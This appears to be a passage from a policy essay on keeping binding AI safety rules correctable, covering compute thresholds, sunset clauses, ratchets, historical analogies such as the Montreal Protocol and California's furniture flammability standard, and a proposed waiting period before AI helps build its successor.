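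Ord does not think this works for every task. Extra reasoning helps most with problems whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics and programming, and many techniques eventually stop helping. But someone who wants to do harm may need only a few very good answers, and can afford to spend heavily on each. Lawmakers would also struggle to add run-time compute to the threshold, since the same model would then be regulated or unregulated depending on how somebody used it. Ansari (2026) finds in *Beyond Training* that the EU's threshold, the revoked American one and the UK's looser benchmarks all ignore run-time compute.

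Training has changed too. In May 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because the later stages usually added around 1 per cent. About four months later, researchers developed new methods for training models to reason, and developers began to expand the later stages very quickly. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that these methods cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it was better at many useful tasks. The AI Act's recitals had been more cautious than Heim and Koessler, and suggest counting fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data as well.

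In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model inherits much of the larger one's ability. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) says this "decouples" what people can deploy from the original training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o3-mini, were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. A regulator could add the large model's training compute to the small model's total, but would then have to decide how much of it to count and how to treat a developer who had only bought access to the large model.

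Ordinary efficiency gains have the same effect more gradually. Ord estimates that better algorithms and cheaper chips together cut the cost of training a GPT-4-level model about fourfold a year. At that rate, a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $6 million two years later. Cheaper chips don't change how many operations a training run takes, but they let more developers afford to cross a threshold set in operations. Better algorithms let other developers reach the same ability without crossing it.

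### How quickly the threshold ages

The thresholds can also err in the opposite direction, by covering too many models. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it estimated were at or above 10^25, and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. The 33 included video generators and models that newer, smaller ones had outperformed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI later projected more than 200 above 10^26 by 2030. An agency that planned to examine a few exceptional models would have to examine hundreds, or examine each one less carefully.

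The training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year over the past decade. At that pace, a threshold equal to the largest training run will be only a tenth of the largest run 17 to 20 months later, about as long as a legislature may take to pass an amendment. In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects anything the best models can do to be widely available, without restrictions, in under a year. METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, which suggests that even these figures may understate the pace.

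The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), has called fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges what the thresholds are for. They recommend using compute only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, then testing those models to decide which safeguards are needed. The EU's 10^25 threshold is also only a presumption, and the Commission may designate a model below it or change the number. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that this flexibility will matter much, because an office with few staff will rely on whatever cutoff it has.

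Defending a compute threshold as a filter works when crossing it has minor consequences, but the threshold has to be a better proxy for danger as the consequences become more severe. If a harmless model crosses a reporting threshold, its developer fills in some forms. If a law forbade training above 10^25 operations, it would ban that harmless model and still allow a dangerous one trained with 10^24.

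The link between compute and ability may not keep weakening. Caputo wrote when companies were reportedly disappointed by their largest training runs, and he thought progress through ever-larger runs might be ending. Epoch AI argued later in 2025 that developers would soon exhaust the easy gains from reasoning methods and return to larger runs. If Epoch AI is right, compute may again become a better guide to ability, and a legislature that repealed its compute threshold in 2025 would have acted too soon.

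The EU's legislators first wrote rules for particular uses of AI and added general-purpose models late, and then reasoning models disrupted the new provisions. In *A Moving Target*, Anton Leicht draws on this history to doubt that anyone yet knows enough to regulate advanced AI comprehensively. He still opposed the ten-year freeze on state laws, because the same uncertainty means lawmakers might suddenly need to act.

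### Effort spent on the letter of a rule

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia's engineers spent time modifying its A100 and H100 chips to fit just within the limits, and the company sold the new versions in China. The modified chips were still useful for training AI. A year later the Commerce Department banned them too, waiving the usual 30-day wait, but they would have stayed legal if the original rule had been frozen.

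Developers can similarly work around rules that depend on tests. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) argues that whole development processes now revolve around standard tests and safety audits, and that measures degrade when people optimise for them. It criticises the habit of replacing each spoiled test with a new one as though every failure were a separate technical problem. The problem is worse for a frozen rule, because nobody can replace its test. xAI's honesty score of 49 per cent against a limit of 50, and the pressure Karnofsky felt at Anthropic to find that models lacked dangerous abilities, may both be examples of optimising for a measure.

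Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, warn that audits and disclosures create only an appearance of oversight if the government has nobody able to judge them. As a comparison, they cite American environmental impact statements, which cost perhaps $250,000 to $2 million each. But they also quote a government report that found little information on the statements' benefits, so the expense alone doesn't show that the money is wasted. They would rather leave most AI harms to the courts, which can adapt old principles to new facts. That approach suits defamation or a car crash better than a catastrophe, after which it may be too late to sue.

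### California's flammable sofas

California's 1975 furniture standard, Technical Bulletin 117, had all four costs. It required the foam inside furniture to withstand a small open flame for 12 seconds. Manufacturers found that the cheapest way to pass was to add flame retardants to the foam. Since California was too large a market to ignore and few companies wanted to make two versions of each sofa, much of the country got the treated foam.

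The test exposed bare foam to a flame, but a sofa's foam is under fabric. In a real fire the fabric usually ignites first, and the flames that reach the foam are much larger than the one in the test. Many furniture fires also start with a smouldering cigarette, which an open-flame test doesn't simulate. In 2012 the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission reported that in its open-flame tests of whole chairs, treated foam gave no practically significant extra protection. The chemical industry maintained that the retardants gave people more time to escape.

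Meanwhile the chemicals were escaping from the foam into household dust. Several studies linked one group, the PBDEs, to lower scores on tests of children's mental development. These studies were observational, so they can't rule out every other explanation, but they agreed well enough to worry regulators. In 2003 California banned the main PBDE used in furniture but left the flammability standard in place, so manufacturers switched to other retardants, including one that clothing companies had withdrawn from children's pyjamas in the 1970s. When Heather Stapleton and colleagues tested foam from 102 American couches in 2012, they found flame retardants in 85 per cent.

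In 2013, 38 years after the standard took effect, the state replaced it with a test of whether fabric resists smouldering. Manufacturers can pass the new test without chemicals, and they had until January 2015 to comply.

A state agency wrote the old rule and could change it without new legislation, a supermajority or a treaty. But the companies that sold the chemicals had a lot of money at stake and campaigned against reform, while most of the people breathing the dust did not know about it. Bills to change the standard failed several times before the governor ordered the agency to act in 2012. A safety rule can create an industry that depends on it, and that industry may preserve the rule as effectively as a formal lock. AI auditing and testing companies could one day have a similar interest in preserving the tests they are paid to run.

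### The disputed price of nuclear regulation

Critics of AI regulation often cite nuclear power as a useful technology that safety rules made too expensive. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that constantly changing requirements had quadrupled the inflation-adjusted cost of an American plant between the early 1970s and early 1980s. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering et al., 2016) found that costs roughly tripled for American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and completed before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Nuclear plants don't have to become more expensive, since costs in South Korea fell by about half over several decades. However, critics have questioned the Korean figures because they came from the industry.

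In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that more than half of the American increase from 1976 to 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which is there purely for safety, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety regulation explained only part of that increase. Workers at recent plants were up to 13 times less productive than the industry expected.

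These findings don't quite contradict Cohen's. Regulation can increase soft costs, for example when workers wait for an inspector or engineers redraw a half-built plant to meet a new requirement. But poor management can also increase them, and the accounts don't clearly separate the two causes. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, were licensed under a reformed process that combined permission to build and operate in a single licence. They still opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion. Regulation probably explains a good part of the American cost increase, though much less than all of it.

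Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels. If regulation stopped companies from building even a modest share of the nuclear plants they otherwise would have, it may have caused more deaths than it prevented.

Nuclear regulators, however, tended to keep tightening the rules rather than freezing them, and much of Cohen's complaint is that requirements kept changing while plants were under construction. A builder who knew the rules would stay the same could at least have finished the original design. For AI, this counts against repeatedly tightening rules without removing any, and slightly in favour of keeping rules stable during a project.

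### A fixed line that lasted

Since 1990, Britain has barred scientists from growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. A committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed this fixed limit in 1984, and many other countries adopted it in law or in guidelines. The primitive streak, the first sign of the body's layout, appears at around 14 days, and after that the embryo can no longer split into twins. The committee knew that people disagreed deeply about when an embryo begins to matter morally and that no biological fact would settle it, but everyone could understand a 14-day limit and an inspector could check it.

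Supporters credit the limit with allowing embryo research to continue for decades with public consent. We can't know what would have happened without it, but British research avoided the kind of political deadlock that blocked federal funding in the United States.

For most of that time, the limit prevented very little, because scientists could not keep embryos alive in the laboratory for much more than a week. In 2016 two teams kept them alive for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the rule, and some researchers then began to ask for a longer limit. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed the 14-day limit from its list of prohibitions. It recommended public discussion and case-by-case review, but proposed no new limit. Critics said that scientists were abandoning the promise as soon as it got in their way. The society's guidelines could not override national laws,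 and Britain kept its 14-day limit. In late 2024 the British regulator proposed extending it to 28 days, which would require Parliament to amend the Act.

The request to extend the limit on embryo research might be a warranted correction, because research between days 14 and 28 could help explain miscarriages and birth defects, and nobody could do this research when Parliament set the limit. The request also looks like a change made under pressure, because it comes from the people the limit restricts. Anthropic's pause pledge raised the same doubt about motives, because it was easy to keep until it threatened to become a burden.

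A 14-day-old embryo is the same today as it was in 1984, so the limit still refers to the stage that Warnock's committee had in mind. By contrast, training with 10^25 operations produces a much more capable model now than it did in 2023. Even the embryo rule now has a gap, since scientists can build embryo-like structures from stem cells, which the British limit does not cover. A fixed line for AI would have the best chance of lasting if it described something whose meaning doesn't change with the technology. "No model may control nuclear weapons" is a better candidate than any number of operations, although it addresses only a small part of the danger.

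### Lives and growth lost to delay

If advanced AI could cure diseases, each year of delay would result in the deaths of people it would have saved. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work drew much attention to the dangers of AI, makes this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

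His simplest calculation concerns people who are alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If a successful superintelligence gave them the low yearly death rate of a healthy young adult, their life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. A 3 per cent chance of this gives an expected 42 years, which is more than the 40 they have now. Building superintelligence would therefore increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone was below about 97 per cent.

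That compares building superintelligence now with never building it. A rough calculation shows how a temporary freeze differs. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If the chance of catastrophe is now 20 per cent, a one-year delay breaks even for people alive today if it lowers that chance to about 19.4 per cent. A ten-year delay has to lower it to just under 14 per cent. A year of serious safety work might well achieve the one-year reduction. It is harder to believe that the tenth year would still reduce the risk by as much, unless the problem turns out to be slow to solve.

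Bostrom's more detailed models also account for safety progress, people's preference for earlier benefits, and differences in quality of life. Under many assumptions, the best policy in these models is to move quickly until the technology is nearly ready, then pause briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. His paper therefore argues much more strongly against a long freeze than against a short, well-timed one.

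The main objection is that Bostrom leaves out people not yet born, which he does deliberately to see what follows for those now living. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted future generations and concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The two papers are consistent, but they show how much the answer depends on whose lives count. Someone who gives future people even a small weight will accept a much longer delay, provided it reduces the risk.

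Another objection is that the 1,400 years are speculative. Superintelligence might cure ageing slowly, or only for a few people, and a patient would want better evidence before agreeing to the operation. People could also still use existing models and specialised tools for medical research during a freeze on larger models, so they would lose only the benefits that require more powerful general models.

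Estimates of the economic loss vary just as much. In 2023 Goldman Sachs thought generative AI might raise world output by 7 per cent over ten years. Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), put the gain in American productivity at no more than 0.66 per cent over the same period. Both estimates predate today's models and may be too low. They also include gains from wider use of existing technology, most of which would continue under a freeze on new models.

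### What accumulates during a pause

A halt to training may also make the eventual restart more dangerous. While companies can't train larger models, chips and algorithms keep improving. When the halt ends, companies can use all these improvements at once. AI then advances in one very large step, rather than through a series of slightly stronger models that each give people time to find problems. Nora Belrose made this case in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023).

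Kumar and Manning use an estimate that the world's stock of computing power suitable for AI grows 2.25-fold a year, through both more chips and better ones. At that rate, the stock would be about 11 times as large after a three-year halt. If, hypothetically, algorithms also became twice as efficient each year, a developer could start with about 90 times the effective compute it had before the halt.

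Companies could use the extra chips to run models as well as to train them. Ord points out that if a new model needs 100 times as much computing power for each task, its developer can run only a hundredth as many copies, which limits its initial effect. A stock of idle chips would let the developer run many more copies from the first day, making that effect larger. If the halt covered only training, developers could also keep improving existing models during it by letting them reason for longer.

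But a halt would itself affect the growth of chips and algorithms. Companies buy so many chips because they expect to train and sell better models. If they expected a long halt, they would buy fewer, and chipmakers would build fewer factories. Progress in algorithms also depends on computing power. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or serving customers. A halt that also limited large experiments would therefore slow the search for better algorithms, though it would be harder to enforce, and small experiments could continue.

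Without the halt, companies would have reached the same level earlier, with less time for safety research. People may therefore be better prepared after a halt, even if progress restarts abruptly, though they would miss the experience of handling the intermediate models. Ending the halt in steps could recover some of that experience.

The accumulation argument is strongest against a halt that stops only the largest training runs, leaves chip production and research alone, and ends on a date known in advance. Companies would have a strong reason to stockpile chips and prepare for that date. The argument is weaker against a halt of uncertain length, because few investors would pay for chips that might sit idle for ten years. But that uncertainty would also make it harder to keep safety researchers and their funding in place.

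## Ways of keeping a binding rule correctable

A California agency could have replaced the state's flammability test for furniture at any time but took 38 years to do so. Giving somebody the power to correct a rule is therefore not enough. Something has to prompt them to use that power, they need to know what evidence would justify a change, and lawmakers must decide in advance what happens if they do nothing.

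### Rules that expire unless someone renews them

A sunset clause prompts legislators to reconsider a rule by setting a date when it will expire unless they renew it. In principle, they will look at how the rule has worked before they vote, but anyone who wants it to expire doesn't need evidence against it.

In 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act with a ten-year term and strong support from both parties. The act protects companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats with the government and one another. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reported that the White House wanted to renew it for another ten years. But some members of Congress resisted, including Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the committee responsible for the bill and wanted to add limits on the government's role in policing online speech.

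The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. Cybersecurity Dive reported that officials and executives were alarmed that the government might be receiving less information. Congress revived the act on 12 November, in the bill that ended the shutdown, but only until 30 January. The act then lapsed for four days, until President Trump signed another renewal, described in Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). That renewal lasted until 30 September 2026 and, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, applied retroactively from the first expiry. In September the House approved another extension, to 11 December, as Alger reported in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (2026).

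A retroactive renewal can restore legal protection to companies that kept sharing threat information during the lapse, but it can't recover the warnings that more cautious companies held back. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) adds that repeated short renewals make it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on the act. The first lapse didn't lead Congress to improve the law either, since the November extension changed only the expiration date.

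If a ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models had lapsed for the same six weeks, a developer could have lawfully published weights, and renewing the ban later would not have recalled them. Sunset clauses also make lobbying against a law easier. A company needs a majority in both houses of Congress to repeal a permanent law, but it may only need a committee chair willing to delay the vote to get rid of an expiring one.

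Legislators can schedule reviews of a safety rule without making it expire. For example, a law could require an agency to review the rule every two years and Congress to vote on the agency's recommendations, while the old rule stays in force until Congress replaces it. Deadlock would then preserve the rule, whether it was good or bad. A sunset clause, which ends a rule unless legislators renew it, makes more sense for a rule that would do great harm if it were mistaken and that people could do without for a few weeks.

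### Letting an agency update the details

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a legal text that the Commission adopts itself. The Commission must do so when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. It first consults experts from the member states. The new threshold then becomes law unless the Parliament or the national governments object within three months, a period that either can extend by another three months.

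Blocking a change made by the Commission takes a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority of the governments, so the change takes effect if the legislature is divided. The Commission's power to make such changes lasts for five years from August 2024 and is extended for another five unless the Parliament or the governments object. Deadlock would therefore prolong this power, whereas it ended the American cybersecurity act.

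However, the threshold stays the same until the Commission proposes a new number, so a company that prefers the old one can lobby the Commission not to act. The instruction to follow the state of the art also allows changes in either direction. As the largest models grow, the Commission could raise the threshold to cover only the most advanced ones, even if a model at the old threshold is as dangerous as before. It could also lower the threshold because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same amount of training. A company could therefore press for the higher number without asking the Commission to break any rule.

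California's legislature kept the power to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. If the legislature doesn't act on the recommendation, the old definitions stay, even if everyone agrees they are out of date, but the report may at least put pressure on legislators to act.

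A federal law that delegated more to an agency would need careful wording. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that judges must decide what an unclear statute means without deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. If Congress wanted an agency to revise an AI threshold, it would be wise to grant that power explicitly, along with the power to replace the metric the threshold uses. Revising the threshold alone may not be enough. American officials kept raising the limit on supercomputer exports long after the metric behind it had stopped working.

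Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that even an expert agency could keep a compute threshold useful through regular updates. The agency would have to define which computing counts as training when developers use models to generate training data for other models and often restart failed training runs from an earlier point. A developer might also use a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then use that design to train a new model below the threshold. If the agency covered the new model because of how its design was found, it would have to decide how much of the discovery to credit to human researchers, and whether to cover later models that the new one helps to design. Companies would have reason to choose whichever counting method kept them under the threshold.

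### Easy to tighten, hard to loosen

A ratchet makes safety rules hard to loosen but leaves them easy to tighten, because companies under commercial pressure usually want looser rules. A regulator might tighten a safeguard on its own authority as soon as a test goes badly, but need a published study and a supermajority of an expert board to relax it.

In the earlier illustration, the expected loss was 3 a year without a lock, and 2 or 4 with a full lock, depending on whether the rule had a 0.4 or a 0.8 chance of being mistaken. Suppose that half of the mistakes leave the rule too lax. A full ratchet lets people correct those by tightening the rule, so the loss falls to 0.4 × 0.5 × 5 = 1 in the first case and 0.8 × 0.5 × 5 = 2 in the second. In the second case, the ratchet is worse than no lock if more than three-quarters of the mistakes make the rule too strict. Easy tightening may raise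 that share, because each mistaken tightening stays in force.

American food law had a ratchet of this kind. In 1958 Congress forbade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. In 1977 the FDA proposed banning saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because rats that ate very large amounts of it had developed bladder tumours. The law did not let the agency decide that ordinary doses were safe. After protests from dieters and people with diabetes, Congress suspended the ban but required a warning label. Researchers later concluded that the tumours came from a process peculiar to rats, and Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000.

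Congress suspended the ban because of public pressure, years before there was good evidence that it was a mistake. The decision was probably right, but Congress was lucky. A company selling a popular and dangerous AI model could organise the same kind of protest.

A regulator can limit the damage from mistakenly tightening a rule by making the change provisional. American drug law allows the Attorney General to place a new drug in the most restricted class for two years, extendable by one, before completing the usual scientific review. In 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used this power for a family of substances related to fentanyl. Congress then extended the restriction several times and made it permanent in July 2025. An expiry date is therefore weak protection against an overly strict rule when legislators would look reckless for letting it lapse.

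A tightened AI safety rule could expire after a year unless the agency published evidence for keeping it. If it expired, developers would return to the previous safeguards, so the public would still have a rule in place.

### Lasting duties and changing guidance

Legislators can also write a duty broad enough to last and leave the details to guidance. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The regulator publishes approved codes of practice for particular dangers and can revise them with a minister's consent, without a vote in Parliament. An employer may depart from a code but, if prosecuted, must show that it met the duty in some other way.

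An AI developer under such a law could adopt a better safeguard than the one in the guidance without waiting for the regulator. It also could not defend an obviously dangerous release merely by pointing out that no code mentioned the danger. However, somebody must decide what is reasonable, and courts usually do so only after an accident. Guidance could answer some of the complaint New York's governor made about the first RAISE Act, but a regulator under pressure can weaken the guidance while the statute looks as strict as before.

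Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the duty to companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. They estimate that five to ten American firms are working at the frontier. The duty would still cover one of these firms if it found a way to train a dangerous model with little computing. The regulator could also examine matters that aren't specific to one model, such as how the company protects its algorithms or watches for employees who might sabotage its safety systems. American law often regulates banks and insurers at the company level because their products change quickly.

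Spending is also only a rough sign of danger. A spending test might miss a small company that cheaply distilled a leading model, and it could cover a large company that spends heavily on harmless systems. But it would cover a laboratory that spends billions on research and has nothing to sell yet. SB 53 would not treat that laboratory as a large developer, because of the law's revenue test. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the covered companies should have to do. Their approach makes it less likely that a law will soon cover the wrong developers, but legislators would still need a way to correct the duties it imposes.

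### How governments tightened the ozone treaty

In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. At first it covered five CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. Developed countries were to halve their use of the CFCs by the end of the century, which soon proved far too little.

The treaty lets governments change the limits on a listed chemical through an "adjustment". Panels of scientists and other experts report to them at least every four years. A government that wants a new limit must circulate its proposal at least six months before the parties meet. The parties first try to reach consensus. If they can't, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, provided that this includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. About six months after the official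 notice, the new limit binds every party, including any that voted against it. No national parliament has to ratify it.

To add a chemical to the Montreal Protocol's list, governments need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. This can be much slower than an adjustment, which needs no ratification. In 1990 governments used an adjustment to require developed countries to phase out the original CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. In 2016 they agreed on an amendment to add HFCs, which had replaced CFCs and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. It took effect in 2019 for the countries that had ratified it, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

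A government that joins accepts future limits it has not seen, but only on chemicals it has already agreed to control. The voting rule also prevents rich countries from imposing limits on poor ones, or the reverse. In practice, the parties have settled adjustments by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have helped, because a country that refused to compromise could end up bound by a text it had done little to shape.

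An AI treaty could use the same division. Suppose governments agreed to control models that can help someone build a biological weapon. They could later change the tests or safeguards for such models by a qualified vote, but would need ratification to add controls on a new kind of danger. If the treaty had listed only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, governments would have needed the slower process of ratification when reasoning methods arrived, whereas they could have used a vote if it had listed dangerous abilities.

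Industries put pressure on the Montreal Protocol mainly through its exemptions. Developed countries were due in 2005 to stop using methyl bromide, a gas farmers use to kill soil pests. That year the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of its 1991 use, largely for growers of crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. But applicants had to show they had no feasible alternative, a technical committee reviewed each request, and the exemptions expired unless the parties approved new ones. The exemptions shrank to almost nothing over the following decade or so.

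Nearly all the adjustments made the limits stricter, so the Protocol is good evidence that governments can tighten a binding rule quickly, but much weaker evidence about whether they can safely loosen one.

### How biologists relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. Researchers had recently learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and the group feared that someone might create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from cancer-causing viruses. The group had no power to enforce the pause, but scientists seem to have respected it. Their letter also called for an international meeting early the next year, so everyone knew when the pause would be reconsidered.

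At that meeting, held at Asilomar in California in February 1975, scientists decided to replace the pause with precautions that depended on the risk of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biomedical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, required weakened bacteria for some of the riskier work, and banned a few kinds of experiment. A university that ignored them could lose its NIH funding.

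NIH researchers then tested some of the fears by putting DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into bacteria and exposing mice to them in a maximum-containment laboratory. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. Specialists in infectious disease also concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into an epidemic germ. The NIH began to relax its guidelines at the end of 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s, and nobody has since traced an epidemic to this work.

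Researchers who wanted fewer restrictions supplied much of the evidence for removing them, so outsiders had reason to be suspicious. It helped that the revised guidelines of 1978 allowed the NIH director to make major changes only after giving public notice, getting advice from a committee, and finding that the change posed no significant risk to health or the environment. It also helped that Joseph Califano, the health secretary, added people from outside the field to that committee.

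Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further in finding neutral judges. In 1976 its city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents who did not work in the field. After months of hearings, the panel recommended letting the research proceed with some extra safeguards.

Members of Congress tried to put rules on recombinant DNA into a statute in 1977, but no bill passed. That probably made later corrections easier, because the NIH could relax its guidelines without waiting for Congress to pass another act. It also meant that compliance was voluntary for companies that took no federal money.

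### Whether frontier AI offers the same conditions

| | Ozone | Recombinant DNA | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders check the danger? | Yes, by sampling the air | Largely, by repeating published experiments | Only partly, because developers control access to unreleased models |
| Does old evidence stay useful? | Yes, the chemicals do not change | Mostly, because many experiments used the same strain | Less so, because new models have new abilities |
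| Can people learn safely? | Yes | Mostly, in sealed laboratories | Partly, but some evidence requires training stronger models |
| What did the rule cost those it restricted? | Large producers could sell substitutes | Delay and expense, but few had products to lose | Potentially a company's market position |

The first row may matter most. In 2018 scientists reported that one banned CFC was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. Other researchers traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The scientists could do this work without permission from the factories or honest reports from governments. AI regulators have no equivalent of the atmosphere to sample, so independent evaluators need legal access to developers' models and records to make similar checks.

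As with the early ozone treaty, a few large companies do most of the relevant work in frontier AI, so a regulator can know all of them and visit them regularly. The NIH could loosen its rules on DNA experiments once and leave them loose, because an experiment that proved safe in 1979 was still safe in 1985. But an AI regulator that relaxed a safeguard because this year's models were harmless would need to check again next year. The relaxation should therefore apply only to the models that evaluators have tested, and the stricter rule should stay in place for stronger ones.

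### A waiting period before AI builds its successor

Amodei's November 2026 essay outlines a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the pace of frontier AI development. *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Diario TI's Spanish-language summary, explains how the last two would work.

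The speed limit would apply when a developer had trained a much more capable model. For an initial 60 to 90 days, the developer could not use it to advance the next frontier models, except in safety work. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Diario TI mentions no power to shorten it, so if the wait proved useless or too long, Congress would presumably have to change the rule. The simplest remedy would be to let the agency shorten the wait too, after publishing its evidence and taking advice from people with no stake in the developer.

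The fifth principle relies more on delegation. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. The essay leaves the values of these thresholds to an agency such as CAISSI, which already works with Anthropic on testing. This avoids writing a number into law that may soon be wrong, and it bases the rule on measured ability instead of computing power. But it also gives companies a strong reason to influence the agency, whose decisions could stop a training run worth billions.

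Amodei also wants two ways to make up for a federal rule that turns out too weak. As thezvi quotes him, the law "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", and complying with it should not protect a company from being sued. States could then add safeguards without waiting for Congress, and courts could hold a company liable for carelessness that the regulator had overlooked. Neither measure would help if the federal rule were too strict.

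A developer might avoid the waiting period by improving its models in many small steps, none of them large enough to count as "much more capable". The agency could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait, but it would need a common measure of ability. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's suggestion of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a step toward such a measure. But a model can be only slightly better at predicting text and still be much more useful for research, so a rule based on perplexity alone could also be misspecified.

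Even a well-enforced waiting period may delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) only modestly. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) put the proposal into a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed ASI by 126 days, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In his first essay on pacing, Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two".

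In these results, each day of waiting adds about 2.6 days of delay when the wait is short and 2.1 when it is longer. Even at the lower ratio, a wait of about 174 days would produce a one-year delay. These figures come from one model of a process that nobody has observed, so they are better for comparing waits than for predicting dates. They still suggest that the agency's power to lengthen the wait could matter more than its initial length. A wait may also have benefits that such a model leaves out. For example, it would give evaluators two or three months to find dangerous behaviour in a new AI model before it started shaping the next one.

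Anthropic's own wait could provide some early evidence. Amodei called it an experiment that may grow longer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). In his view, even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). If Anthropic published what its staff discovered during each 14-day wait and how much research they had to postpone, a regulator could use that evidence to set the legal period instead of guessing.

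Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts that the required reports and tests would be effective. He can't see how to specify a risk report that a company couldn't easily game. The same problem would affect the agency's later corrections, since it would learn about its mistakes largely from companies that might benefit from them. Embedded evaluators could help if they reported directly to the agency. According to Diario TI, a rival proposal from OpenAI's leaders relies on standards that companies agree among themselves and gives the government no specific role. Companies could then change a standard quickly, whether to fix it or to weaken it.

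### Preparing to regulate later

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, April 2026) proposes that governments avoid heavy rules for now and build the ability to regulate well when the need becomes clear. It assumes that transformative AI may arrive within about ten years and that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks. Since nobody knows what form it will take, rules written today may be the wrong ones. But officials can't learn to judge a frontier model in the week after a disaster, so they need to develop that ability beforehand.

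Winter and Bullock's programme would require companies to report on their systems and protect employees who disclose dangers. Governments would build up their own testing and share information with close allies. Governments would also write definitions that officials can update faster than a statute, and voluntary security standards for protecting model weights. Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be negligible, with taxpayers paying most of the cost. Their argument is close to the economists' case for keeping options open, but they add that a government must pay to have the option at all.

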